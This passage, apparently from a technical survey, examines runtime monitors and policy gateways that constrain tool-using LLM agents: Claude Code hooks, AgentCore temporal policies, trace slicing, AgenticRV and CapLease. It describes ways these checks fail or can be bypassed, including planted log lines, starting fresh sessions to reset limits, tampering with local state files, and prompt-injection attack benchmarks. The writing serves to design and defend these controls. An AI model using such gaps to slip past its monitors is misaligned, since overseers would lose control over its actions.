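The monitor should save the state and $k$ in one transaction. If it saved them separately and crashed in between, it could apply an event twice or skip one. Applying an edit twice does no harm to the one-bit monitor, but applying a refund twice makes a refund counter wrong. Claude Code can also produce duplicates, because a tool call deferred by a hook triggers `PreToolUse` again when the session resumes. A counter should therefore store each `tool_use_id` and count it once.

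Full replay is simpler than starting from a snapshot, and it works even after a team has added a rule or fixed a bug in the update function. A snapshot from the old version might contain the bug's effects. Full replay is rarely too slow. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal rules, processed at least 52,000 events per second with no more than 14 MB of memory. At that speed, a session with 50,000 events takes about a second. Snapshots are more useful when the log is very long or when old parts of it are deleted. Claude Code deletes sessions after 30 days by default.

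Claude Code's own transcript is the obvious log to replay. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* describes a session as the prompt plus every tool call, tool result and response. But the harness writes the transcript asynchronously, so the file may lack the latest events after a crash. Each subagent also has its own transcript, so a monitor that replays only the main one misses the subagents' edits. The files are also on the local machine, where the agent may be able to change them.

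It is safer for the monitor to keep its own log and number each event while holding the lock. It can then check the transcript for tool calls missing from the log, for instance because a hook failed.

Recovery should run in a shell-command hook at `SessionStart`. When someone resumes a session, Claude's first response waits for these hooks to finish, so the monitor can restore its state before the agent acts. A failed `SessionStart` hook doesn't stop the session, so the hook should write a marker when recovery succeeds, and the `PreToolUse` hook should block restricted actions until it finds that marker. A background session that is still running needs no recovery when someone resumes it. According to Anthropic, resuming it opens the running session and doesn't load the transcript.

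### Replaying recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed existing agent logs through MonPoly to find out which rules the logs could support. The logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads, and from all 483 attack chains in STAC, in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. No agent ran during the study, so it measured which recorded runs a monitor would flag, but not how an agent would react to being blocked.

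The researchers wrote five general rules. Each one requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. For deletion the rule is

$$\square\,\forall a.\,\big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big)$$

where $\square$ means "always" and $\blacklozenge$ means "at some time in the past". MonPoly flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. In the banking tasks, it flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. The researchers consider this suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

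The false alarms occur because the AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rules flag every risky action, legitimate or not. A list of forbidden tool names would give the same verdicts.

The study also shows how a wrong event definition can disable a rule. Its monitor originally identified approvals by searching tool names for words such as "confirm" and "ack" (short for "acknowledge"). But "ack" also occurs in "slack", so the monitor treated `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval and stopped enforcing the rules for the rest of the run. The figures above come from the corrected version.

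The researchers defined five levels of detail by removing fields from the banking logs, to measure what each kind of information contributes. The rule here covers only money transfers.

| Level | What the log records | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks that a planted line can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | actions only | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| R1 | also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
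| R2 | also a trusted source for the recipient's details | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| R3 | also approvals | no data | no data | no data |
| R4 | also times and changes of state | no data | no data | no data |

At R1, the monitor flags a transfer only if the recipient hasn't appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. A legitimate run and an attack can make the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The recipient's account number appears in the transaction history in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attack. The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but the recipient check does seem to reduce false alarms. Across 700 harmless banking runs with many models, it removed 75 false alarms and added none.

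R1 and R2 give identical results until an attacker targets the monitor. At R1, one planted line that looks like account data made the monitor accept the attacker's account as known in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The planted line no longer works at R2, where the monitor accepts an account number only from the response to a lookup that the agent itself made. Protecting the state file is not enough if an attacker can write the events that the monitor reads, because replaying a manipulated log during recovery restores the manipulated state.

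R3 and R4 could not be evaluated because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained an approval or a timestamp. Timestamps would be easy to add, but someone has to give an approval. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user never approves a proposed action. STAC has several user messages per chain, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

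For comparison, the study also examined 1,980 runs from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask the user before it changes a booking or an order. These runs average about seven user messages, and in 52.5% of them the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. The study doesn't report detection rates for tau-bench because the benchmark contains no labelled attacks. The comparison still shows that the attack logs lack approvals because of how those benchmarks work, and that logs from agents that talk to their users can contain them.

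### Which rules a log can restore

A monitor can rebuild a rule's state from logs alone if the rule depends only on tool calls and their results. For example, it can recover the exact number of refunds, or whether the agent has read a customer record, if the logs contain every such event. This requires the subagents' logs too, and rules about order also require the order of events across logs.

A crash during a call leaves the log incomplete. If the log contains a refund request but no result, the customer may or may not have received the money. The monitor can query the payment provider, or count the refund as issued until the outcome is confirmed.

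Changes made outside the harness may not appear in the log. If a colleague edits a source file while the agent is stopped, replaying the log will restore a test pass that is no longer valid. For the deploy rule, the monitor can catch this by comparing the code's current fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code that passed the tests. But the monitor can't tell from the current state whether an agent read a file last week.

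For rules with time windows, a hook can add a trusted timestamp as it writes the event. Approval rules need a record of the approval and what it covered. In tau-bench, none of the 26 tools records an approval, so the permission exists only in the user's words. A program would have to interpret a sentence such as "yes, go ahead" and link it to a particular action. It is best to do this when the user writes the sentence, and to store the result under an identifier that also prevents the agent from reusing the approval after a restart. If the log has no such record, the monitor should ask the user again.

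## Session history held by a gateway: temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

A hook runs on the same machine as the agent, so the team has to protect the hook's state file from the agent and make parallel hooks take turns. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building and running agents, instead keeps both the monitor and its state in a gateway, away from the agent. Agents can call tools, language models and other agents through this gateway. In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, rules that depend on what has already happened in a session. The gateway records the calls it receives, checks each new one against the rules and blocks any that they don't permit. AWS's launch announcement, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, argues that limits belong in the gateway because they then hold even if the agent's code has defects.

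Compaction can't shorten this history, and a crash of the harness doesn't erase it. But the history contains only calls that went through the gateway. If a coding agent edits a file through its local shell, the gateway has no record of the edit.

### A rule in Dogwood

Teams write temporal policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar, AWS's older policy language, with rules that can depend on earlier events. A Cedar rule gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains.

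AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event. The gateway records a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when the tool fails or a policy denies the call. All three contain the call's arguments, and a `response` also contains the result.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that needs an approval from the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. The deploy rule fits this pattern:

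```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Deploy", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"RunTests"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.commit: context.input.commit,
        output.passed: true
    }
};
```

The rule lets the agent deploy a commit if the test tool reported through the same gateway, within the past hour, that the commit passed. `context.input` means the arguments of the current call, and `output` means the result of the earlier one. The test tool has to report which commit it tested. The gateway then needs no record of edits, even those made through the shell, because edited code gets a new commit that hasn't passed yet.

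AWS's own deployment example, in *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, is weaker. The stated requirement is that tests must pass, but the rule only checks that the agent called the test tool earlier in the session. A test run from before the latest edit would satisfy the rule, and so might a run in which the tests failed.

Dogwood has operators for four common kinds of condition:

| Operator | Meaning | Example from AWS |
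|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | a matching event occurred in the time window | transfer money only to an account that the agent looked up in the past hour |
| `since within` | an event occurred in the window, and a condition has held ever since | allow one transfer per approval |
| `count` | the number of matching events | block the fourth transfer within five minutes |
| `sum` | the total of a field over matching events | block the transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 |

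When a rule refers to the same action that the gateway is checking, the current request counts too. This is convenient for limits, since a rule that allows three transfers can block any request that brings the count above three. But a cooling-off rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of any transfer `request` would block every transfer, because each one matches itself. AWS's cooling-off rule looks for a `response` instead, which the current transfer doesn't have yet.

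The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, so the test tool in the deploy policy needs its own permit rule. Without one, each test run would leave an `error` in the history and the agent could never deploy.

InfoQ reports that rules about history can take longer to evaluate as the event log grows, and that the tools that analyse Cedar policies mathematically don't support temporal conditions. AWS has since released a preview of Greenlight, a service in which a language model drafts policies and automated reasoning looks for conflicts between them. Before deploying a proposed rule to the gateway, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). Pogorelec doesn't say whether the conflict check covers temporal conditions. Support for multi-agent systems is still only planned.

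### From the user to the agent and back

Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to transfer $500. The assistant runs in AgentCore Runtime, the part of the service that hosts agents. The request passes through the gateway twice, once on its way to the agent and again when the agent calls the transfer tool.

| Step | What happens | How the session identifier travels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the application sends the user's request to the gateway | in a header, next to the user's credentials |
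| 2 | the gateway forwards the request to the agent | in a token that the gateway creates, which also names the user |
| 3 | the agent calls the transfer tool through the gateway | in a new token that Runtime obtains in exchange for the old one |
| 4 | the gateway checks the transfer against the session's history and, if the rules permit it, forwards it to the tool | the gateway takes it from the new token |

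AWS calls this token a workload access token. It carries the session identifier, the identity of the original caller and a list of the AgentCore services the request has passed through. AWS signs it, so nothing along the way can change the identifier or the caller without invalidating the signature. The agent's code never has to handle it.

If the assistant delegates part of the job to a second agent in Runtime through the gateway, the token is passed on in the same way, so both agents' transfers count towards one limit.

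The shared history also mixes the agents' work, but the deploy policy above still distinguishes their branches because it compares commits. The token's list of services might help distinguish the agents, but AWS doesn't include it among the fields a rule can use.

A token expires after 15 minutes. AWS doesn't explain what happens if an agent works for longer than that before its next tool call, as agents on long tasks often do.

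The token also doesn't pass between AWS accounts or Regions (the geographic areas into which AWS divides its data centres), so temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in different ones. Within one account and Region, if a request passes through another company's API gateway or a cluster that the team runs itself, the team has to write the code that makes that component forward the token.

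AWS has published two different accounts of what the gateway does when a request has no session identifier. According to the documentation, the request fails if the gateway has any temporal policies. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a blog post from August 2026, says the gateway generates an identifier. The request would then have an empty history, and a prohibition based on earlier events would not apply. The documentation is more likely to describe current behaviour, but a team can easily check by sending a request without an identifier.

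A rule at one gateway can't use events from another, even if both gateways receive the same session identifier. Every condition about the past must include `eventResource: resource`, which restricts it to events at the gateway handling the current call. If an agent opens a patient's record through one gateway and sends an external message through another, a rule at the second gateway can't match the first event. All the tools a rule mentions should therefore be behind the same gateway.

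### Where a session begins and ends

The application chooses the session identifier, which can be any string of up to 128 letters, digits and hyphens. AWS recommends a random one. The first request with a new identifier creates the session.

The gateway combines the identifier with the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same identifier have separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends the same identifier shares one history. One caller's transfers then use up another's limit, and an approval for one caller could presumably permit another's sale. AWS calls temporal policies on such gateways "advisory only".

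AWS recommends one session per conversation as a starting point. For a limit such as ten transfers a day, the application can instead give each user a permanent identifier, so that starting another conversation doesn't reset the count. But unrelated tasks then affect each other. If the agent opens a patient's record for one task, it may be unable to send external messages for any of that user's other tasks until the next day. Using one session per task avoids this, but the application has to track which calls belong to which task.

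If every request has a new session identifier, the gateway has no history to check. AWS says that this effectively disables temporal policies. That is true of limits and prohibitions, but a rule that requires an earlier approval would block every call.

A session expires after 24 hours without activity, and the application can't close it sooner. The longest time window in a rule is also 24 hours, and according to the August post the gateway deletes older events. A session that stays active can therefore continue after the gateway has deleted its early events. In AWS's healthcare example, an agent that has read a patient's chart is barred from making external calls for the rest of the session. If the agent reads the chart at 9 a.m. on Monday and keeps working, the rule stops blocking external calls at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, although the patient's data may still be in the agent's context. AWS's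 *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describe an option, added in August, for hosting agent sessions of up to 14 days.

A long pause has a similar effect. If someone resumes the agent after a weekend, the policy session will have expired. The application may send the old identifier, but since any first request creates a session, the gateway will probably start an empty one without returning an error.

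When a team adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends every open session governed by the changed set of policies, and the next request in each session fails with HTTP status 409. AWS says it does this because the recorded history no longer matches the rules. A monitor with a complete log could replay it under the new rules, but AgentCore requires the application to start a new session with no history. An application that does this automatically after a 409 error also discards the record of every sensitive read, so tightening one rule may briefly weaken several others that depend on that record.

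### Three rules in a fresh session

A new session resets the monitor, so some rules block calls they should allow (fail closed) and others allow calls they should block (fail open).

| Rule | Old session | New session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a share sale needs a recent approval | the sale has its approval | the gateway blocks the sale | fails closed |
| no external calls after a sensitive read | the agent has read a patient's chart | the gateway allows an external call | fails open |
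| at most three transfers | the agent has made three | the gateway allows three more | fails open |

AWS warns that the transfer limit is not a security control against a determined caller, because callers supply the session identifier and can reset the count by starting a new session. A new session also defeats the rule in the healthcare example, but AWS gives no warning there. AWS presents that rule as protection against data theft even when an attacker has manipulated the agent's prompts, which is true only if the agent can't start a new session.

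Whether an agent can choose its own session identifier depends on how the team connects it. If the request reaches an agent in Runtime through the gateway, the identifier arrives in the signed token. But some agents call the gateway directly. In AWS's code samples for Strands Agents, its agent framework, the program that runs such an agent puts the identifier in a header. An agent that can run its own code with that program's credentials can send any identifier. The team can prevent this by having a separate service hold the credentials, create the identifiers and make the calls.

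At the same time, AWS introduced gateway limits that don't depend on the policy session. They can cap each user's requests, model tokens and open connections per second or per minute. These caps will slow an agent that is stuck in a loop, but they can't enforce a limit of three transfers a day or a limit on the total amount of money. For those, the team needs a permanent identifier for each user or a limit in the payment system.

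The healthcare rule is harder to repair. A team could replace the prohibition with a requirement that a reviewer approve each external message before it is sent. A new session would contain no approval, so the rule would fail closed and the gateway would block the message. But a reviewer would have to check every external message, including harmless ones.

### Calls that overlap

The gateway records a tool's `response` shortly after the call completes. If an agent obtains an approval and immediately requests the transfer, the approval may not be in the history yet, in which case the gateway will deny a legitimate transfer. AWS advises sending the dependent call only after receiving the earlier response. Its authoring guide also says to wait until the gateway has recorded the response, but it doesn't explain how a caller can tell. The harness could retry a denied call after a brief pause.

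The same delay can let a forbidden call through when the rule is a prohibition. If the rule checks for the `response`, the agent can make an external call after it receives the patient's chart but before the gateway records the `response`. The rule should check for the `request` instead, because the gateway authorises the read before the tool returns any data.

Spending limits depend on the same choice. InfoQ retells AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three transfers of $2,000 sent at once. If the rule adds up responses, the total is zero at each check because no transfer has finished, and all $6,000 goes out. If it adds up requests, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the gateway denies the last transfer. Adding up requests in effect reserves the money before the agent spends it, but a failed transfer still counts toward the cap until the time window passes.

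AWS's rule for single-use approvals permits a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. When an agent sends two transfers at once, neither has completed, so a single approval can cover both. Checking for requested transfers instead of completed ones would not fix this, because every transfer would match its own request and the gateway would block them all. The payment service therefore has to refuse the second use of an approval.

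The August post says that a session can have at most one authorisation request at a time. This restriction applies only to the gateway's check, so several tool calls, such as transfers, can still run at once. If the gateway records each request before it starts the next check, a limit on requests will be exact. AWS's documentation of temporal policies doesn't mention the restriction, and neither source says whether a second simultaneous check waits or fails. Parallel subagents in one session would face a short delay if it waits and an error if it fails. A team could test this by sending four transfers at once under a limit of three and checking what happens to each.

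AWS recommends narrow sessions because of this restriction. But if each subagent has its own session, each also has its own allowance of three transfers. A team that wants its subagents to share one limit has to accept some waiting or enforce the limit elsewhere.

Since October 2026, the gateway has supported tools that return a task identifier immediately and deliver the result later, which suits long test runs. It is unclear from the AWS release notes whether the gateway records a `response` when it receives the identifier or when it receives the result. If it records one on receiving the identifier, a rule that only requires a `response` from the test tool would allow a deployment while the tests are still running. The deploy policy above also requires `output.passed` to be true, which a task identifier alone can't satisfy.

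The release notes for September to November 2026 list no changes to temporal policies themselves. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood for handoffs between agents and for locks, which could let one agent finish a step before another begins.

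## Separating interleaved histories: the AgenticRV experiments

A session identifier keeps one session's events apart from another's, but a single session may contain several tasks. Suppose an agent handles two security incidents, A and B, at the same time. It may send an outside party a report on an incident only after a manager has approved a report on that incident. A monitor could store one "approved" bit for everything or one bit per incident:

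| Step | Event | Single bit | Bit for A | Bit for B | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | manager approves A | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| 2 | agent requests a report on B | 1 | 1 | 0 | block |
| 3 | agent requests a report on A | 1 | 1 | 0 | allow |
| 4 | manager approves B | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 5 | agent requests a report on B | 1 | 1 | 1 | allow |

With the single bit, the monitor allows the report at step 2. Splitting the trace on the incident label gives "approve, report" for A and "report, approve, report" for B. B's trace starts with a report that nobody has approved, so the monitor blocks that report.

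### Slicing a trace

Roşu and Chen (2011), in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, developed this kind of splitting into a general method called parametric trace slicing. The team writes a rule as if there were only one incident, then puts a binder $\Lambda$ in front to apply it to each incident separately:

$$\Lambda i.\;\square\,(\text{report} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approve})$$

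A binding $\theta$ gives values to labels, for example $i \mapsto A$. The slice of a trace $\tau$ for $\theta$ keeps an event $e$ if the event's own binding $\theta'$ agrees with $\theta$ and contains no further labels, which Roşu and Chen write as $\theta' \sqsubseteq \theta$:

$$(\tau\, e\langle\theta'\rangle)\!\upharpoonright_\theta \;=\; \begin{cases}(\tau\!\upharpoonright_\theta)\,e & \text{if } \theta' \sqsubseteq \theta\\ \tau\!\upharpoonright_\theta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

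*A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017) defines the whole trace as obeying the rule if every slice does. The monitor keeps one state per binding, so it doesn't have to store the slices. When a new event arrives, the monitor updates the state of each slice the event belongs to, using the same update function as for a single incident.

A rule can have several labels. Suppose a report must also go to a recipient whose address the agent has verified. Verifying recipient X matters for reports to X on either incident, and approving A matters for reports on A to anyone. With two incidents and two recipients, the monitor may need four states, one for each combination. The report itself may be the first event that carries both labels, so the monitor must be able to combine what it stored for A alone with what it stored for X alone. Older versions of JavaMOP, a monitoring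 tool for Java programs, couldn't do this because they required the first event in each slice to carry every label. That requirement would rule out many agent rules, since approvals and checks come first and usually carry only one label each.

An event without labels belongs to every slice. This is right for an event such as "all outside reports suspended", but it is dangerous for approvals. If a faulty log drops the label from the approval for incident A, that approval also counts for B and every other incident. A monitor should ignore approvals that have no label.

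The right label depends on the rule. Slicing a shared refund limit by incident, for example, would give each incident its own allowance.

Slicing also lets many machines share the work. In *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, Basin, Krstić and colleagues describe an audit of access rules at Google that covered 26 billion events from about 35,000 computers. They split the log into 10,000 slices and checked each policy on 1,000 computers in 2 to 12 hours.

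### Adapters and views

Slicing works only if events reach the monitor with the right labels. An agent's actions often pass through several pieces of software, each with its own event format. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a Python package with an adapter for each of three such systems. LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs of steps, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. The adapters convert events to a common format that records the source, the time, whether the action is about to happen or has finished, and the scope if available.

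| Adapter | What it can hold and block | What it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | starting a graph, explicit state updates, guarded tools | individual steps, routes, many model calls, checkpoints |
| MCP | tool calls and resource reads | results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | outgoing messages and task requests | status updates, responses, finished work |

An adapter can block only calls that go through its wrapper. The A2A adapter can stop a task request from leaving, but it cannot control the remote agent once that agent has the task. The delay is small. A guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds without monitors and 1.2 with eight monitors that responded immediately.

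The team chooses which event fields each monitor receives and converts them into that monitor's input format. In Ferrando's incident-response example, a temporal monitor built with Reelay receives true-or-false values such as "approval completed". A second monitor, an ordinary Python function, receives only the text and destination of each report. It checks the destination against a list and searches the text for a test string that stands in for a secret. The action goes ahead only if neither monitor detects a violation.

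Ferrando tested the pair on seven scripted workflows with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Reelay alone missed a report to an unapproved destination and a report whose secret text the application had wrongly classified as harmless. The report monitor alone missed two repairs, one with no approval and one with an approval that was too old. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones.

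Filtering events can also change what a rule means. Reelay's rule required an approval within the last six steps, where a step is an event that the monitor receives. If a team stops sending diagnostic events to the monitor to save work, the monitor counts fewer steps since an old approval and may accept it after it should have expired.

### When a view is sufficient

Ferrando gives an exact condition for a view that leaves out nothing the rule needs. Let $H$ be the set of histories that can occur in a deployment, $obs(\tau)$ what the monitor receives from history $\tau$, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer. The view is sufficient if

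$$\forall \tau, \tau' \in H:\quad obs(\tau) = obs(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

A correct monitor is possible only if histories that look the same to it never require different answers. If two such histories do require different answers, every monitor with this view gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. Otherwise, a correct monitor is possible because all histories that look the same share one answer. The condition doesn't provide a method for building that monitor.

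When the view has no incident label, "approve A, report on B" and "approve A, report on A" both become "approve, report", so they fail the condition. A monitor could block both, but that would also stop a legitimate report.

The condition also depends on which histories can occur. If the application never handles two incidents in one session and each session has its own monitor state, the first history never occurs and the monitor doesn't need the label. If the team starts handling incidents in parallel within a session, the same view is no longer sufficient, even though nobody has changed the monitor.

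A recorded run in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows a similar loss of detail. An agent searches a database, reads from it, calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then calls `delete`. The study's general rule keeps only "approval, destructive action" and drops the arguments, so it would give the same verdict if the confirmation had been for one record and the deletion for another.

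### Approval in one system, report in another

Ferrando then tested the rule about approvals and incidents on an agent that ran its approval tool locally in LangGraph and its report tool behind MCP. Neither adapter alone recorded both events. The application set an incident identifier before each run, and the tool calls in that run inherited it.

There were seven scripted paths with eight report requests, two of them safe. In one path the approval matched the report, and in another it belonged to the other incident. One had no approval, and one had only a claim of approval in the report's own arguments, which the monitor rightly didn't accept as evidence. The remaining paths tested the report monitor's content checks and recovery after a rejection. Ferrando ran all seven with three different views for the temporal monitor:

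| What the temporal monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| the same events without the incident label | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, separated by incident | 0 | 2 |

The unsafe report in the second row is the report on B after the approval for A. The other five unsafe requests either had no approval or failed the content checks, so the missing label made no difference to them. Only one request tested this kind of mix-up, so the 1 in 6 is not an error rate. In the third row, the monitor never received an approval, so it blocked all eight requests, including the two safe ones.

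A scripted path can prove that a view is insufficient, because the proof needs only one pair of histories with the same view and different correct answers. Scripts can also cover short histories exhaustively. Ferrando compared Reelay with a separately written checker on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events and found no disagreement. Four events can't exceed a six-step limit, so further tests varied the age of the approval from one step to eight.

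Scripts can't show how often a real agent would report on the wrong incident, or whether a real application would label its events correctly. The label in the experiment identifies the run, not the subject of the report. If an agent working on incident A put details of incident B in its report, the report would still carry A's label and pass the approval check. A small Llama model chose the actions in only four further runs, each with a fresh monitor state, which Ferrando offers as illustrations. AgenticRV doesn't separate parallel tasks automatically, so the team using it has to provide the labels and the state for each task.

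### Attempts and effects

In the recovery path, the monitors block a report that contains a secret and later allow a public version. This recovery depends on how the rule treats a blocked request. The first attempt permanently violates a rule such as "the agent never requests a forbidden report", even if the monitor blocks the attempt. If the policy blocks every request while the rule is violated, the agent can never send a report again. That may be appropriate when one attempt is serious enough to end the task.

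Ferrando's monitors instead check whether the current request is permitted, given what has already happened. The blocked attempt stays in the audit log but doesn't count as a sent report. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would also let the agent continue, but it would erase the monitor's record of the approval and any later withdrawal.

As with AgentCore's requests and responses, the team has to choose which event each rule uses. Ferrando's temporal monitor counts an approval when it completes, but checks repairs and reports when they are requested, while the adapter can still stop them.

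### When blocking prevents harm

Ferrando proves that a monitor of this kind prevents all unsafe effects under certain assumptions. Let $u$ be the sequence of effects completed so far, $x$ the effect that the agent now requests, and $L$ the set of safe sequences. Every beginning of a safe sequence must itself be safe. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every effect passes through a point where an adapter can hold it.
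2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the monitor checks $x$ against the actual $u$.
3. The monitor rejects $x$ whenever $ux$ is not in $L$.
4. A rejection or a monitor failure stops the effect.

The sequence of completed effects starts empty, which is safe. If the monitor blocks $x$, the sequence doesn't change. If it allows $x$, the new sequence $ux$ is in $L$. By induction, the completed effects are always safe.

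An unguarded shell command breaks the first assumption, and a hook that lets calls through when it crashes breaks the fourth. The second assumption can fail even when every component works as designed. Suppose a company has two database servers, and at least one must always be running. Agent 1, working on incident A, needs to shut down server 1 for repairs, and Agent 2, working on incident B, needs to shut down server 2 for the same reason.

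| Order in the log | Event | Servers running, according to the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 requests shutdown of server 1 | 1 and 2 | allow |
| 2 | agent 2 requests shutdown of server 2 | 1 and 2 | allow |
| 3 | server 1 shuts down | 2 | |
| 4 | server 2 shuts down | none | |

Either shutdown alone is safe, and the monitor checked each against a history in which no server had shut down yet. The log has every event in the right order, so AgenticRV's ordered queue of events doesn't prevent this anomaly, which database researchers call write skew. Ferrando notes that when operations are concurrent, checking and releasing an action must be one indivisible step, unless a separate argument shows that the rule is safe without it. Slicing by incident would make the problem worse, because each shutdown would fall in a different slice and the monitor would allow both even if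 they happened an hour apart.

The monitor could hold a lock from the check until the shutdown completes. Alternatively, it could record server 1 as unavailable as soon as it allows the request, and undo the entry if the shutdown fails. Unrelated calls could then continue during the shutdown.

### Decisions based on old information

A lock around the tool call doesn't help if the agent made its decision on outdated information. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a code file and writes a second file that calls one of its functions. While the first agent's model is still working, another agent renames the function. Each agent does its task correctly, but the program no longer works. Models take seconds or minutes to reason, while tools usually take milliseconds, so other agents have plenty of time to make such changes. Holding a lock while the model reasons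 would make the other agents wait.

In a test that Yang and colleagues cite, a group of coding agents scored 63.3% when each had its own worktree and 55.5% without that isolation, slightly below the 57.2% of a single agent. According to *S-Bus* (2026), LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen have no rules about which agent may write to shared text, so developers have to manage this themselves.

One remedy is to check, when the agent acts, whether the data it relied on has changed. In an example from *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), an agent has read a data snapshot as validated and is about to promote it. A routine audit update and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. A monitor that compares only version numbers therefore has an insufficient view in Ferrando's sense, and it has to block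 the promotion in both cases to be safe. Checking the validation status at the moment of the write can distinguish the two cases.

Instead of blocking an agent, *CoAgent* (2026) notifies it that the information behind its plan has changed and lets it repair the plan. Classical database methods would make the agent wait or abort.

### Rules that hold in any order

Ferrando assumes that a central layer delivers events to the monitors in the right order. When several machines keep separate logs, the order may be unknown. If two logs each contain ten events from the same second, there are 184,756 ways to merge them. *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2013) shows that checking a rule against such partly ordered logs is intractable in general. Even for rules without data values, deciding whether at least one possible order satisfies the rule is NP-complete.

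Their solution is to use only rules whose verdict is the same for every order that the timestamps allow. The monitor can then check any one of these orders. For some of these rules, it can also treat all events with the same timestamp as simultaneous. Basin and colleagues used such rules in a study at Nokia, where several components kept separate logs of how they used data from people's phones. The earlier *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2011) reports monitoring an application that produced millions of log entries a day.

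The approval rule doesn't qualify as it stands. If an approval and a report on the same incident both have the timestamp 12:00:05, the verdict depends on which came first. A version that does qualify requires the approval to have an earlier timestamp:

$$\square\,\forall i.\,\big(\text{report}(i) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[1,60]}\,\text{approved}(i)\big)$$

The approval must now be between 1 and 60 seconds old. Basin, Gras and colleagues make the same kind of change to a rule about access to medical records in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*. The new rule rejects a legitimate report that follows its approval within the same clock second. Accepting any approval with the same timestamp would instead let an agent send a report just before the approval. The strict rule is better for an agent that can retry a second later.

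Even with a suitable rule, the monitor may receive events late. In the system of Basin and colleagues, each log also sends watermarks, which indicate that no older events will follow. The monitor processes a timestamp once every log has passed it, so a single silent log can delay all verdicts. This delay may be acceptable in an audit. When an agent is waiting for a verdict, the monitor can safely decide at once only for rules that fail closed, such as the approval rule. To enforce a ban on posting after a sensitive read, it has to wait for the logs.

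In the medical-records example, services attach a session number to every request that a user's request triggers, much as AgenticRV's tool calls inherit an incident identifier. These labels reduce the uncertainty about the order of events. The approval for A and the report on B are in different slices, so it doesn't matter which came first. Within a slice, the messages between agents can often establish the order without a shared clock.

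## Approvals and budgets used by several agents: CapLease and escrowed credits

Knowing the order of events isn't enough to tell whether an approval still has a use left, because the reply reporting an action's outcome can get lost. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent receives a single-use token and sends it with the payment request. The bank transfers the money, but the network loses the acknowledgement. The agent can't tell whether the transfer happened, so it tries again. The payment tool rejects the token because the agent has already used it. The agent then requests a new token. The token service, which records only which tokens are spent, issues one, and the bank transfers another $500.

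*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic replay, in which one approval leads to two transfers even though each token works only once. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when an agent changes its plan after an unclear reply, resumes after a crash, or passes the job to a subagent that requests its own token. Making tokens single-use doesn't limit how many the service issues for one approval, so the service has to keep a record of the approval itself.

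### What makes two requests the same approval

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, is a monitor for tools with serious effects, such as payments, messages and deletions. An earlier check decides whether the agent may take the action at all. CapLease then decides whether the approval has any uses left. Its monitor state is a ledger of approvals, which the paper calls authorization instances:

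$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the action, including the user, the operation, all its arguments and the target. The confirmation event $e_u$ is the specific occasion when the user said yes, and $b$ is the number of times the agent may carry out the action.

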